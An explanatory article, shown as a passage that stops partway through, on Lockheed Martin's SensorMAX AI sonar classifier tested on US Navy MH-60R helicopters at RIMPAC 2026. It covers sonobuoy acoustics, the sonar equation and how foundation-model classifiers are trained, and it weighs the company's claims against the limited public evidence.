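# SensorMAX, the AI submarine-hunting aid the US Navy tested in 2026

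## The test off Hawaii in July 2026

SensorMAX, made by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, is software that helps the crews of submarine-hunting helicopters identify underwater sounds. In July 2026, two US Navy helicopters carried it while hunting a submarine off Hawaii, and operators on the ground taught the software new sounds during the flights. The test took place during RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific), a multinational naval exercise that the US Navy hosts around Hawaii every two years. The 2026 exercise ran from 24 June to 31 July and involved 30 nations, five submarines and more than 197 aircraft, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *RIMPAC 2026 comes to a successful conclusion* (2026).

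### What happened

Both helicopters were MH-60Rs, which the US Navy relies on to hunt submarines from its ships. Lockheed Martin's subsidiary Sikorsky builds them. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), the crews dropped sonobuoys, disposable floating microphones that listen under water and radio back what they pick up. SensorMAX continuously monitored the sound from the buoys and helped the crew identify its source. Data also went to a ground station, where operators labelled the sound of any new target, adjusted the software to recognise it and sent the update to the helicopter over an encrypted data link. A small company called Fuse supplied the means of delivering these updates securely. Lockheed Martin did not say whether the operators were sailors or its own staff.

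The announcement describes the target only as "an undersea threat", which could mean a submarine or a device that imitates one in training. Richard Whitfield, the programme's principal systems engineer, told the defence publication Janes that after an earlier trial against a standard training target, the Navy's sponsors proposed another attempt at RIMPAC "on the real thing" (Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*). So the target was a real submarine, presumably one of the five in the exercise. Neither the announcement nor the interviews that followed give its name.

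Lockheed Martin did not say in its announcement which part of RIMPAC the helicopter flights belonged to. The at-sea phase included training in anti-submarine warfare, which means finding, following and, in war, attacking submarines. After it came a free-play scenario in which, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet, opposing forces reacted to one another. The difference matters because a submarine that follows an agreed track is much easier to find than one whose captain is trying to get away.

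Lockheed Martin's engineers were also working at RIMPAC with Saildrone and Liquid Robotics, which make uncrewed surface craft. Liquid Robotics' Wave Glider carried a low-frequency listening array quite different from the sonobuoys that the MH-60R normally uses, and the engineers planned to use sound from that array to update the helicopter's software. Administrative restrictions on the exercise range prevented this demonstration, according to Laird (2026), in *Putting the Artisan's Brain in a Box*, an interview with Whitfield and his colleague Rob Ziemba. Whitfield remained convinced that the method works, based on system checks and data from an earlier exercise. He may be right, but the flights off Hawaii provide evidence only about sonobuoys, while the announcement looks forward to a fleet that "can leverage any acoustic sensor".

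The test took place in July 2026, though it is often misdated to August. Peck and Fabey both put the flights in July, and RIMPAC was over by August. Lockheed Martin announced the test on 5 August and referred only to "this summer". The mistake seems to come from the date of *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), which brought the test to a wider readership through Defense News on 10 August.

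SensorMAX is software, not a vehicle or a weapon. Lockheed Martin's product page, *SensorMAX*, presents it as a suite of applications for interpreting sensor data. The software assesses sounds and passes the results to the crew, who fly the helicopter that carries the torpedoes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* likewise describes an aid that lets aircrews work through more data, with the operators still in place. The phrase "submarine hunter" in both headlines can also mislead readers, because it makes SensorMAX sound like a drone.

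### Why navies hunt submarines, and how they listen

RIMPAC illustrated the danger. On 12 July the Canadian submarine HMCS Corner Brook hit a retired American cruiser, the former USS Mobile Bay, with torpedoes. Five days later the American submarine USS Columbia fired Harpoon anti-ship missiles at a retired amphibious assault ship, the former USS Peleliu. Both ships sank in water 15,000 feet deep. Olson (2026), who reported the sinkings for Stars and Stripes, listed Army helicopters, a rocket launcher, a Japanese destroyer and a Spanish frigate among the other attackers, so neither sinking can be credited to a submarine alone.

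A submarine differs from the rest of that list because its victim may not know it is there. It can fire from a distance and under water. In a preview of the exercise carried by Seapower's *RIMPAC 26* (2026), the US submarine force said the purpose of its Harpoon firings was holding enemy warships at risk and "denying sea control". A submarine can do this without firing, because an admiral who suspects that one is nearby must either use ships and aircraft to look for it or keep valuable ships out of the area. According to the UK Defence Journal, anti-submarine warfare has become a growing part of RIMPAC as China's submarine force has expanded and Russian submarines have returned to patrolling the Pacific.

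Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radar, so crews search for submarines largely by listening. Passive sonar detects submarines by listening only. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, which can reveal a silent submarine but also warns its crew of the search. Crews drop sonobuoys in patterns to cover a stretch of sea. The MH-60R also carries a dipping sonar, which it lowers into the water on a cable while hovering. At a ceremony reported in NAVAIR's *New Leadership Takes Helm of Air ASW Systems Program Office*, Rear Admiral Tony Rossi said that without sonobuoys and the processing that goes with them, submarine-hunting aircraft would be "much like a gun without bullets".

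The sea is full of noise from engines, animals and weather, and a sensor operator on the MH-60R has to decide which sounds matter. The operator watches the sound as a moving picture and learns over years what the patterns mean. The UK Defence Journal notes that trained operators have not kept pace with the amount of sound to interpret, and similar software projects exist for the P-8A, the Navy's submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, and within NATO.

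Lockheed Martin's engineers give a more specific reason for their project. The operators who learned to hunt Soviet submarines are retiring. Their successors spent much of the past two decades on operations in the Middle East, where submarines were not the main threat, and the skill declined. Whitfield told Laird that one instructor, Chris Moon, has trained nearly every MH-60R sensor operator over forty years, and that the work began with the question of how to get Moon's "brain in a box".

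The system in the box is largely a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, as an email filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. This one takes a stretch of sound and names its source, such as a cargo ship or a particular type of submarine. Engineers train the program rather than writing rules for telling these sources apart. They give it recordings that people have already labelled, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the numbers inside it until the answers improve. A classifier can recognize only the kinds of things included in its training, so it may give an unfamiliar vessel the wrong name or no name. Even a familiar vessel can sound different when sea conditions change, which is why Lockheed Martin puts so much weight on retraining, or adjusting the classifier again with fresh examples.

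A classifier can miss a submarine, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a target when there is none. A classifier that reports fainter resemblances will miss fewer submarines but raise more false alarms. False alarms use up fuel, sonobuoys and the crew's attention, and they add up with the number of buoys. Suppose, with invented figures, that each buoy's feed produces one false alarm every two hours. On a four-hour flight, a crew would have two to deal with if it watched one feed and sixteen if it watched eight.

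### What Lockheed Martin claims

In its announcement Lockheed Martin made four main claims:

- An aircrew can manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, double the capacity of older equipment.
- Retraining the software on a new sound takes under five minutes.
- Ground operators can send the updated model to the helicopter while it is in flight.
- Helicopters working with the software detect and track underwater threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods do.

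Anyone present could have checked how long the retraining took and whether the update reached the aircraft, and there is little reason to doubt either claim. The figure of eight feeds is similarly easy to check, but it measures only how much a crew can keep in view (the older equipment, by implication, allowed four), not how accurate the identifications are.

Faster detection is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a second crew, or the same crew on another day, looking for a similar target without the software. The announcement states that the exercise "proves" faster detection, but it gives no detection times with or without the software and no false alarm rate. Whitfield told Fabey that the software saved seven and a half minutes in first detecting the target, but that figure comes from the earlier trial against a training target. He said the software performed "better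 than expected" at initial identification during RIMPAC, which is encouraging if true, but he is an engineer assessing his own product.

### Who has spoken and who has not

Almost everything public about the test comes from Lockheed Martin. Devon Rodgers, who runs the company's undersea business, supplied the quotation in the announcement and stressed that the company was spending its own money on the work. Whitfield briefed Janes on 20 August and told Fabey that SensorMAX was ready for real operations. Laird's interview with Whitfield and Ziemba followed on 3 September. The news coverage in between adds useful background on sonobuoys and helicopters but no independent account of the test. Peck quoted nobody outside the company, and the UK Defence Journal attributed its description of the test to the company.

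The Navy has had several natural occasions to mention SensorMAX. The summary that U.S. 3rd Fleet published on 4 August has a section on innovation with four entries:

- an uncrewed vessel that steered itself into the well deck of the assault ship USS Essex to deliver 3D-printed supplies;
- a paired launch of long-range anti-ship missiles from American and Australian patrol aircraft;
- a large demonstration of manufacturing on board ships;
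- the exercise's first coalition forecasting cell for weather and ocean conditions.

The Navy does not mention SensorMAX in the same summary, although it touches on submarine hunting when it notes that South Korea brought its new P-8A to the exercise and that an Australian MH-60R detachment flew from an American destroyer. Vice Admiral Jeffrey Jablon, who commanded the exercise, briefed reporters two days before it ended. The experiments in Olson's report of that briefing involved 3D printing and drone delivery. The U.S. Department of War's *Largest Pacific Joint Maritime Exercise Successfully Concludes* (2026) repeats the Navy's figures for the exercise and also omits the software.

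The Navy had a better opportunity to mention SensorMAX on 13 August, in Submarine Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Pacific Submarine Force Commander visits USS Theodore Roosevelt as RIMPAC 26 Concludes* (2026). There Rear Admiral Chris Cavanaugh discussed the "rapid development of technological advancements in the undersea domain", but he was referring to uncrewed underwater vehicles. Navy officials did not discuss immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology when Janes asked about the future, although the service has publicised a wider effort to modernise the MH-60 helicopter in *Navy advances MH-60 modernization, identifies industry performers for TALON prototype project*. By early December 2026 the Navy had apparently still published nothing that names SensorMAX.

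This is not strong evidence that the test failed. Navies seldom discuss how well they can find submarines, because the information would be most useful to opposing submarine commanders. Two helicopters are also easy to overlook in an exercise with more than 2,400 sorties, and companies often bring equipment to RIMPAC to try it out. The Navy clearly cooperated, since the helicopters were its own and Whitfield credited Rear Admiral Max McCoy with giving the team access to operators and ranges at exercises of this kind.

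The Navy's cooperation does not amount to an assessment of SensorMAX. Fabey observed that the software appears to fit the thinking of Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's most senior officer, about forces tailored to particular missions. The comparison is Fabey's own, with no comment from Caudle on the software. The closest thing to a Navy opinion on record is Whitfield's recollection that its sponsors asked to see the software tried again after the earlier trial.

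## How a helicopter crew listens for a submarine

An MH-60R crew normally hunts submarines with a type of sonobuoy that went into production in 1969, according to *The Evolution of the Sonobuoy* (Holler, 2014). The routine is even older. The crew flies to where a submarine might be, drops buoys, studies the sound and decides what made it. SensorMAX helps with that decision, and its usefulness depends on what happens to the sound before it reaches the helicopter.

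### Getting to the right patch of sea

Helicopters carry too little fuel to search the open ocean at random, so the crew needs someone else to report where a submarine might be. The Navy calls this reported position the datum. *Anti-Submarine Warfare Search Models* (Ben Yoash, 2016), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis about the MH-60R helicopter, assumes that the report comes from a patrol aircraft or a ship's sonar. The submarine keeps moving while the helicopter flies to the datum, so the search area grows. In the thesis's models, the helicopter's arrival time mattered more than its speed or the range of its sonar.

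Someone also has to decide what the helicopter will carry. Buoys, fuel and torpedoes compete for the same weight and space, and Ben Yoash compares them to eyes, lungs and a fist. A crew with too many buoys has to go home before using them all, while a crew with too many torpedoes may never find anything to fire at. One common buoy, the subject of Ultra Maritime's *AN/SSQ-53F DIFAR Sonobuoy* (2026), weighs 9.5 kg, so eight of them weigh 76 kg. (Lockheed Martin agreed in July 2026 to buy Ultra Maritime for $3.45 billion, as Cushman reported in *Lockheed Martin announces acquisition of Ultra Maritime*. The company that makes the software would then make buoys too.)

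On arrival, the crew lays the buoys in a pattern. During the Second World War, Holler writes, an aircraft flew a cloverleaf, dropping one buoy on the submarine's suspected position and four more about two miles from it. This took about 13 minutes. The operator then listened to one buoy at a time and estimated the submarine's position from which buoy was loudest. Modern crews can lay a line of buoys across the submarine's likely path, or a ring or grid around its last known position.

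The spacing between buoys depends on how far away each one can detect the submarine. If the buoys are too far apart, the submarine can pass between them undetected, and if they are too close, the crew wastes buoys on water it has already covered. Computers have helped with this for half a century. The Navy program described in *Modification of the TASDA computer program for inflight use* (1973) chose the spacing based on the sea conditions and how the submarine was operating. It ran in a support centre on shore and was used to brief crews before they left. The thesis began work on a version for the aircraft.

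### Choosing a depth

The crew also chooses how deep each buoy's hydrophone, or underwater microphone, will hang. The AN/SSQ-53F offers 27, 61, 122 or 305 metres. The best depth depends mostly on water temperature.

Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second. According to a naval weapons textbook on the Federation of American Scientists website, its speed rises by about 3 metres per second for each degree Celsius of warming, 1.3 for each extra part per thousand of salt, and 0.017 for each metre of depth. These small differences matter because sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly, and over a kilometre a slight bend is enough to make it miss a hydrophone.

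Snell's law gives the size of the bend. If θ is the angle between the sound's path and the horizontal, and c is the speed of sound, then cos θ / c stays the same along the path. Suppose sound sets off horizontally near the surface, and the water 10 metres down is 2°C cooler. The speed falls from 1,500 to about 1,494 metres per second, so cos θ becomes 0.996 and the sound is heading downwards at about 5 degrees. At that angle it sinks 90 metres for every kilometre. Under these conditions, according to the textbook, almost none of the sound reaches a "shadow zone" that begins about 1,000 metres away.

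A more common arrangement is a layer of evenly mixed water on top of water that gets colder with depth. About 90 per cent of temperature records from around the world have this form. Within the mixed layer, rising pressure bends sound gently upwards, so much of it stays near the surface. Below the layer, the falling temperature bends it down. Relatively little sound crosses the boundary, and submarine captains take advantage of this. When the layer is more than 60 metres deep, the textbook's best depth for approaching a ship unnoticed is 60 metres below the layer. If the layer were 70 metres deep, the submarine would be at 130 metres. A hydrophone at 27 or 61 metres would be in the mixed layer, above the submarine, so the crew would do better to lower it to 122 or 305 metres.

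In deep water, the rising pressure bends sound back up, and it returns to the surface about 50 kilometres from where it started. The same submarine can therefore be inaudible at 5 kilometres and audible at 50. Low-frequency sound can go much farther along a channel about a kilometre down, where sound travels slowest. *Sonar Equation Example*, a page on the educational website DOSITS, describes an experiment to measure ocean temperature in which scientists sent sound from an underwater mountain off California to a receiver near Hawaii, 3,000 kilometres away.

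*An Introduction to the Sonar Equations with Applications* (Coppens and Sanders, 1976) says that sound-speed profiles change with the hour, the week, the season and the place. Salt matters less than temperature in the open ocean, where it hardly varies, but it can change sharply near river mouths, under heavy rain and where two currents meet. The Federation of American Scientists' textbook likens a submarine crossing from the Labrador Current into the Gulf Stream to a person walking out of a field into the woods. Crews can drop buoys that measure water temperature, according to DOSITS's *Sonobuoys*, but a morning measurement may be out of date by the afternoon.

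### From one bearing to a position

When a sonobuoy hits the water, a float inflates at the surface and the hydrophone sinks on a cable to its chosen depth. The cable stretches to keep waves from jerking the hydrophone and masking the signal with noise. A small transmitter on the float sends the sound to the helicopter by VHF radio. Each AN/SSQ-53F can use any of 97 channels, which lets the helicopter receive several buoys at once without mixing up their signals. The analysis takes place on board the helicopter, since the buoy only collects and transmits sound.

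The MH-60R's usual buoy is a DIFAR (Directional Frequency Analysis and Recording) buoy, which picks up both a sound and its direction. According to PAMGuard's *difar Overview*, written for whale researchers who use the same buoys, each one contains a compass, a sensor that responds equally to sound from all sides, and two directional sensors set at right angles. After correction with the compass, one directional sensor responds most strongly to sound from the north or south and the other to sound from the east or west.

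A sound from due north therefore registers fully on the north–south sensor and hardly at all on the east–west one, while a sound from the north-east registers equally on both. In general, the tangent of the bearing is the east–west strength divided by the north–south strength. This ratio is the same for opposite directions, such as north-east and south-west, but a comparison with the all-round sensor shows which is correct.

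A single bearing doesn't give the distance to a sound. A quiet submarine nearby and a loud freighter far beyond it can lie on the same line. The crew needs a bearing on the same sound from a second buoy, and the source should be where the two lines cross. For example, two buoys might be 2 kilometres apart, one due west of the other. If the western buoy gives a bearing of north-east and the eastern buoy gives north-west, the lines cross 1 kilometre north of the midpoint between them.

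In practice the lines are only approximate. The textbook chapter *DIFAR Buoy Signal Processing* describes the buoy's output as a "noisy bearing", and the noise matters much more when the submarine is far away. In the example above, an error of 5 degrees at one buoy moves the crossing point by about 120 metres. If the submarine were 10 kilometres north of the buoys, the two lines would be nearly parallel, and the same error could move the crossing point to anywhere from 7 to 18 kilometres away. The crew would know roughly which way to fly but would have to drop more buoys when it got there.

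The method also fails if the two bearings belong to different sounds. With two ships and two buoys, the lines can cross in four places, two of which are empty sea. PAMGuard's *Advanced Localisation (Triangulation and Groups)* describes how the whale software searches recent recordings from the other buoys for the same call. Submarine hunters have the same problem, so anything that helps an operator recognise a sound should also help them locate its source. Buoys drift, so it also helps to know where they are. The newer model described in Ultra Maritime's *SSQ 53H DIFAR Sonobuoy* (2024), which the company recommends to foreign customers flying the MH-60R, reports its position by GPS.

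### What a submarine looks like on the screen

Wartime operators listened with headphones, but today's operators mostly watch a screen. A computer splits the sound into narrow bands of frequency and plots the energy in each as a spectrogram. Operators see it as a waterfall display, with frequency running across the screen and a new row of dots for each stretch of time. A steady tone puts a dot in the same column of every row, so the dots form a vertical line. A single bang fills one row, and rain brightens a broad band of columns without forming a line.

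Splitting the sound into narrow frequency bands makes faint tones much easier to find. A DIFAR buoy's directional sensors cover frequencies from 5 to 2,400 hertz (cycles per second). If the sea's noise were spread evenly over that range, which is only roughly true, a band 1 hertz wide would contain about 1/2,400 of the noise but all of a steady tone. A tone far too weak to hear can therefore still stand out on the screen.

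Papangelopoulos (2018), writing on a naval analysis blog, divides a submarine's noise into tones, brief sounds and broadband noise, which is spread over many frequencies. The tones come largely from machinery such as pumps, turbines, gears and generators, which turn at steady rates and shake the hull. Each can leave a line on the waterfall. Holler cites the first Soviet nuclear submarines, which had two reactors and two fast-turning propellers. American operators could recognise them from the tones of the turbines, the rate of the propellers and the ratio between the two. The ratio is useful because gears fix it, so the related lines move across the screen together when the submarine speeds up.

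The propeller adds its own tones. Each blade gets a small push as it passes through the disturbed water behind the hull and fins, so a seven-bladed propeller that turns once a second produces a tone at 7 hertz, usually with fainter tones at 14 and 21. According to *Twenty-First Symposium on Naval Hydrodynamics* (1997), the propeller or other propulsor is the largest source of a vessel's noise at moderate to high speeds.

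If the propeller turns fast enough, the pressure behind the blades falls so low that the water turns to vapour. The bubbles then collapse with a hiss, which engineers call cavitation. On a spectrogram it looks like a haze over a wide range of frequencies, often pulsing in time with the blades. Depth suppresses cavitation, so a captain who needs to hurry will go deep first. According to the Federation of American Scientists' textbook, a propeller that starts to cavitate at 50 turns a minute at 15 feet can reach 100 turns a minute at 60 feet before cavitating.

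Water rushing over the hull also makes broadband noise, mostly at low frequencies, which would show as a haze towards the low-frequency side of the display. This noise seldom helps a helicopter crew much. The textbook treats it almost entirely as a problem for the vessel's own sonar, because it fades so quickly with distance, and Papangelopoulos counts it as a significant part of a submarine's noise only at high speed. A submarine trying to hide will be going slowly, so the crew's best hope is a machinery tone, or perhaps a brief clank from a hatch or valve, which shows as a single streak across the waterfall.

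These patterns make up the submarine's acoustic signature, which can change over time. A worn bearing or a loose mounting, for example, can add a new line. The US Navy measures the noise of its own submarines in trials at the start of each operating cycle and at intervals afterwards. It tests them under various operating conditions because some of the noise depends on speed and depth, according to a maintenance manual on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

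### What else looks like that

Merchant ships are the most obvious source of confusion because they contain much the same machinery. A freighter with a five-bladed propeller turning 84 times a minute also produces a tone at 7 hertz. High frequencies fade with distance, so only the lowest tones arrive from a ship very far off. In deep water those tones can carry for thousands of kilometres, and they appear as a few faint low lines, just as a quiet submarine does.

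Fishing boats are awkward in a different way because they go slowly, turn often and change engine speed as they work, which makes their lines wander instead of holding steady like a freighter's. They also run the same sort of engine that a diesel-electric submarine uses to recharge its batteries with its air mast just above the surface.

Whales produce tones as well. The textbook compares some of their calls to a foghorn, and whale researchers drop DIFAR buoys because the calls fall within the buoys' range. A call usually changes pitch or stops after some seconds, while a pump's tone continues, but an operator who has seen only a few rows of the waterfall may not be able to tell them apart. Snapping shrimp make a continuous crackle, like frying fat, which is loudest around sunset. They live in shallow water between 35 degrees north and 40 degrees south, a belt that includes Hawaii. Their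 noise, like that of wind, waves and rain, is more likely to mask a submarine than to be mistaken for one.

An operator has several ways to sort these out. If the crossed bearings lead to a ship the crew can see on radar, the sound is probably the ship's. If several lines share a bearing and their frequencies keep the same ratio, they probably come from one set of machinery. The operator can also detect motion, because a tone is slightly higher in pitch while its source approaches and lower while it recedes. A 300-hertz tone from a submarine passing close to a buoy at 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots, drops from 301 hertz to 299. This bends the line on the waterfall, and the operator can work out the submarine's speed from the size of the bend.

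### How far away a buoy can pick up a submarine

The passive sonar equation puts all of this together:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + directivity − detection threshold

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which adding 3 doubles the intensity of a sound and adding 10 multiplies it by ten. The terms mean the following:

- Source level is how loud the submarine is at a standard distance of 1 metre.
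- Transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the buoy.
- Noise level is how loud everything else is at the buoy, in the same band of frequencies.
- Directivity is how much of that noise the buoy can exclude by being more sensitive in some directions than in others.
- Detection threshold is how far the signal must stand above the remaining noise before the operator can detect it.
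- Signal excess is the margin left over. At zero, the operator detects the submarine half the time.

Real source levels are secret, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the submarine's source level is 130 dB, the noise is 70, the directivity is 3 and the detection threshold is 3. The signal excess then falls to zero when transmission loss reaches 130 − 70 + 3 − 3 = 60 dB. The noise figure is at least plausible, since the textbook's calculation gives 68.4 dB at 300 hertz in shipping lanes with six-foot waves.

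To turn this into a distance we need to know how sound spreads. In the simplest case it spreads out evenly in all directions, like the surface of a growing ball, and the loss is 20 log r, where r is the distance in metres. A loss of 60 dB then corresponds to 1,000 metres. (Seawater also absorbs some sound, but at 300 hertz the textbook's formula gives about a thousandth of a decibel per kilometre.) Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

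| Case | Decibels left for transmission loss | Range | Area around one buoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 | 1,000 m | 3.1 km² |
| Submarine 6 dB quieter | 54 | about 500 m | 0.8 km² |
| Noise 10 dB higher | 50 | about 320 m | 0.3 km² |
| Detection threshold 3 dB lower | 63 | about 1,400 m | 6.3 km² |

The noisier case is plausible. Noise in shallow water averages about 10 dB higher than in deep water and varies much more from place to place, according to TU Delft's *Seafloor Mapping*.

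Software that interprets sound can improve only one term in the equation, the detection threshold. It cannot change how loud the submarine is, how noisy the sea is or how much the sound weakens on its way to the buoy. Directivity depends mainly on the buoy. Holler reports that a later American design, with a vertical string of hydrophones, gained 10 to 15 dB by rejecting shipping noise that arrives horizontally. Nobody has claimed a gain that large for SensorMAX.

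Lowering the threshold by 3 dB doubles the area each buoy covers, without the crew carrying more buoys. The benefit can be even greater than the table suggests. When a layer near the surface traps the sound, the loss beyond a certain distance grows only as 10 log r, and 3 dB then nearly doubles the range. That distance is 940 metres in an example from Coppens and Sanders with a layer 40 metres deep. Smaller reductions may help very little. Lowering the threshold by 1 dB adds 12 per cent to the range, and when Ben Yoash modelled a helicopter searching with a dipping sonar, improvements of 10 to 20 per cent often left the crew needing the same number of dips.

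Reporting more of the doubtful sounds also lowers the threshold but causes more false alarms, so Coppens and Sanders define the threshold for a stated chance of detection and a stated false alarm rate. A claim that software detects submarines farther away is incomplete without both numbers.

These ranges are approximate because the submarine's noise and the background noise both fluctuate. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) therefore treats both as random. A crew will sometimes detect a submarine at 1,500 metres and sometimes miss one at 700.

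### One operator, eight buoys

When a human watches the screen, the detection threshold depends much on that person as well as on the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' textbook lists differences between operators, and even "an individual operator's moods", among the reasons it varies.

The MH-60R has a crew of three, according to NAVAIR's *MH-60R Seahawk*. Two sit in the cockpit, leaving one sensor operator in the cabin. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *ASW Systems*, part of a naval engineering course, each buoy needs its own waterfall display, and showing several small ones side by side is useful but demands great concentration. Many systems instead have the operator work through the display in order, a few sections at a time.

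Detecting a faint tone can be slow. To separate two tones a tenth of a hertz apart, the computer needs about ten seconds of sound, so it can add a fully independent row to the waterfall display only about every ten seconds. A faint tone may be too weak to notice in any single row. If it takes thirty rows for a few extra dots in one column to begin to look like a line, the operator has to wait about five minutes and be looking at the right display by then.

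Experienced operators are better at this. Laird compares the retiring Cold War generation reading a spectrogram to a sommelier reading a wine list. They relied on instinct and pattern recognition, and much of what they knew was never written into a requirement. Whitfield says that skill in reading passive sonar in particular faded during the Navy's years in the Middle East.

The sonar equation gives a rough idea of how such a loss could affect detection range. If a newer operator needs a signal 3 dB stronger than a veteran would, the range in the example drops from 1,000 metres to about 700, and the area each buoy covers halves. The 3 dB figure is a guess, and Whitfield's account is based on experience, not on test scores from operators then and now. If he is right, software that only brought new operators up to the old standard would be worth having, even if it never beat a veteran like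 Chris Moon.

The quality of the software also determines what a crew gains from having the eight feeds in Lockheed Martin's announcement instead of the older four. At the example's range of 1,000 metres, four buoys in a line with no gaps would guard 8 kilometres of sea, and eight would guard 16. The crew could instead use the extra buoys to space the line more closely, so that more than one picks up the submarine and their bearings cross.

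But the number of operators has not doubled. If an operator looks at each waterfall for 30 seconds before moving on, each of four feeds goes unwatched for a minute and a half at a time. With eight feeds, the gap is three and a half minutes, long enough for a whale call or the clank of a hatch to scroll past unseen. The extra feeds are a clear gain only if the software monitors all of them continuously and points the operator to the right one, without raising so many false alarms that checking them takes up the time saved.

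## How the software recognises a sound

To monitor eight sonobuoys at once, SensorMAX has to identify each stretch of sound, or at least flag it for the operator to check. Lockheed Martin has published only an outline of how it does this. Academic researchers have published much more about similar software, mostly using the noise of merchant ships. Their work gives a fair idea of what SensorMAX probably does and where it is likely to perform poorly.

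### What Lockheed Martin has disclosed

SensorMAX runs on what Lockheed Martin calls its Spectral Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large neural network (a program containing millions of adjustable numbers) that engineers train once on broad data and reuse for many narrower tasks. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots. The company compares how its model processes spectral energy, the energy a sensor picks up at each frequency, with how a language model processes text.

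The product consists of SensorMAX Core and five toolkits called Detect, Associate, Segment, Filter and Classify. The company does not explain the toolkits, but most of the names are common terms in signal processing. Detect presumably detects that a sound is present, and Classify identifies it. Segment probably marks which part of the spectrogram belongs to a sound, and Filter removes noise. The purpose of Associate is less clear, but if it matches the same sound across several buoys, it would help crews avoid crossing two bearings that belong to different ships.

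Each classifier takes up less than a megabyte. According to the company, engineers can train a new one in minutes on consumer-grade graphics chips, without a data centre.

Lockheed Martin also says the model is suitable for any sensor that detects energy, whether acoustic, electromagnetic or even gravitational. This is somewhat plausible because a spectrogram of radio signals has the same form as one of sound. But Ziemba told Laird that the team first built the model for a helicopter's sonobuoys and extended it to other sensors later, so it probably works best with sonobuoys.

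The company has not disclosed the network's architecture (how its parts fit together), the recordings used to train it, how many sounds the classifiers can identify, or how often they are right. The saving of seven and a half minutes that Whitfield mentioned to Fabey could come from better recognition or just from a better display. Still, the comparison with language models points to a method that researchers have described in enough detail to follow step by step.

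### From a sound to a list of numbers

The method starts with the same spectrogram that an operator sees on the waterfall display. For example, *A Self-Supervised Approach for Minimal-Annotation Hydroacoustic Data Exploration* (2026) describes a project to find whale calls in hydrophone recordings. The researchers cut the recordings into 128-second stretches and made a spectrogram of each. They then divided the energy at each frequency by its average over about 500 seconds, so that constant background noise faded and changing sounds stood out. This suits whale calls, which come and go, but it would be a poor choice for hunting submarines, because the steady tone of a pump would fade along with the background.

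Next they resized the spectrogram to 224 by 224 dots, cut it into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 dots, and hid 98 of them. The network had to fill in the hidden patches from the rest. In the usual version of this method, a computer compares the guess with the original dot by dot, squares the differences and averages them. It then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this with many thousands of spectrograms. Nobody has to label the spectrograms, because the original patches are the answers. Researchers call this self-supervised training.

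A network must learn some regularities of sound to guess hidden patches well. If a tonal line enters a gap on one side and leaves on the other, the best guess is that it runs straight through. If lines appear at 7 and 14 hertz and the patch covering 21 hertz is hidden, the best guess includes a line there too, because propeller tones come in multiples. Nobody programs these rules, but training tends to build them in because following them reduces the error. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting missing or following words. This is presumably the similarity Lockheed Martin has in mind, though the company has not confirmed that it trains its model this way.

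After training, engineers drop the part of the network that fills in patches and keep the part that condenses a spectrogram into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A spectrogram of 224 by 224 dots contains 50,176 values, while a typical embedding has 768. The individual numbers need not correspond to specific features, such as five propeller blades, but sounds that the network processes in similar ways have similar embeddings.

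### A small classifier on top

The embedding doesn't contain a name. For that, engineers add a classifier, which can be very simple. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding (x) by a weight (w), adds up the results, and adds one more number (b):

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

Each class has its own set of weights, and the software chooses the class with the highest score. Training on labelled examples adjusts only these weights, not the foundation model.

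With five classes, the linear classifier has 5 × (768 + 1) = 3,845 numbers to set, which take up about 15 kilobytes at four bytes each. A foundation model with 90 million numbers, a common size in the research described below, takes up about 360 megabytes. One megabyte can hold a linear classifier with 325 classes, so Lockheed Martin's size limit is consistent with keeping the large network on the helicopter and changing only the small classifier.

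A complete small network can also fit within the size limit, so the limit doesn't prove that SensorMAX works this way. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 157,000 parameters (0.6 megabytes) to sort ships into four types. It scored 0.72 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed ships and wrong labels and counts every type equally. A network 71 times larger did worse on the recordings used to choose between them.

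Training time is a better clue to how the software works. Soti and colleagues also condensed each spectrogram into 256 numbers, the average and the variation at each frequency, and trained a conventional classifier on those. This took under two minutes on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with about four and a half hours for the corresponding small networks, and the classifier was nearly as accurate on that test. Better hardware would shorten both times, but retraining in under five minutes is much easier to explain if most of the work of describing the sound is already done.

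Lockheed Martin's engineers explain the same distinction by comparing the models to bloodhounds. Whitfield told Laird that a conventional model is like a dog raised from birth to chase one thing, so a new target requires a new dog, whereas adapting SensorMAX is like teaching the existing dog a new scent. In the general method, the foundation model corresponds to the dog's nose and the classifier to what it has learned to follow. The comparison is a little unfair to conventional models, which engineers can also retrain, but it captures the practical advantage that setting a few thousand numbers takes far fewer labelled recordings than setting millions.

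### How well it works on ships

A network can help recognise ships even if it learned from quite different sounds. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen existing networks. Three had learned from general audio (mostly YouTube clips), four from speech, seven from birds and other animals, and two from marine life. The researchers froze each network, leaving its numbers unchanged, and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings.

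The researchers used two public collections of ship recordings. DeepShip contains more than 45 hours from waters near Vancouver, divided into cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships. Each recording has a single ship within two kilometres of the hydrophone. ShipsEar, from the Atlantic coast of north-west Spain, is much smaller and has five classes, one of them background noise without a ship. The researchers trained the classifier on earlier DeepShip recordings and tested it on later ones, so most of the ships in the test were new to it. ShipsEar lacks the dates needed for this, so they trained on 80 per cent of its recordings and tested on the rest.

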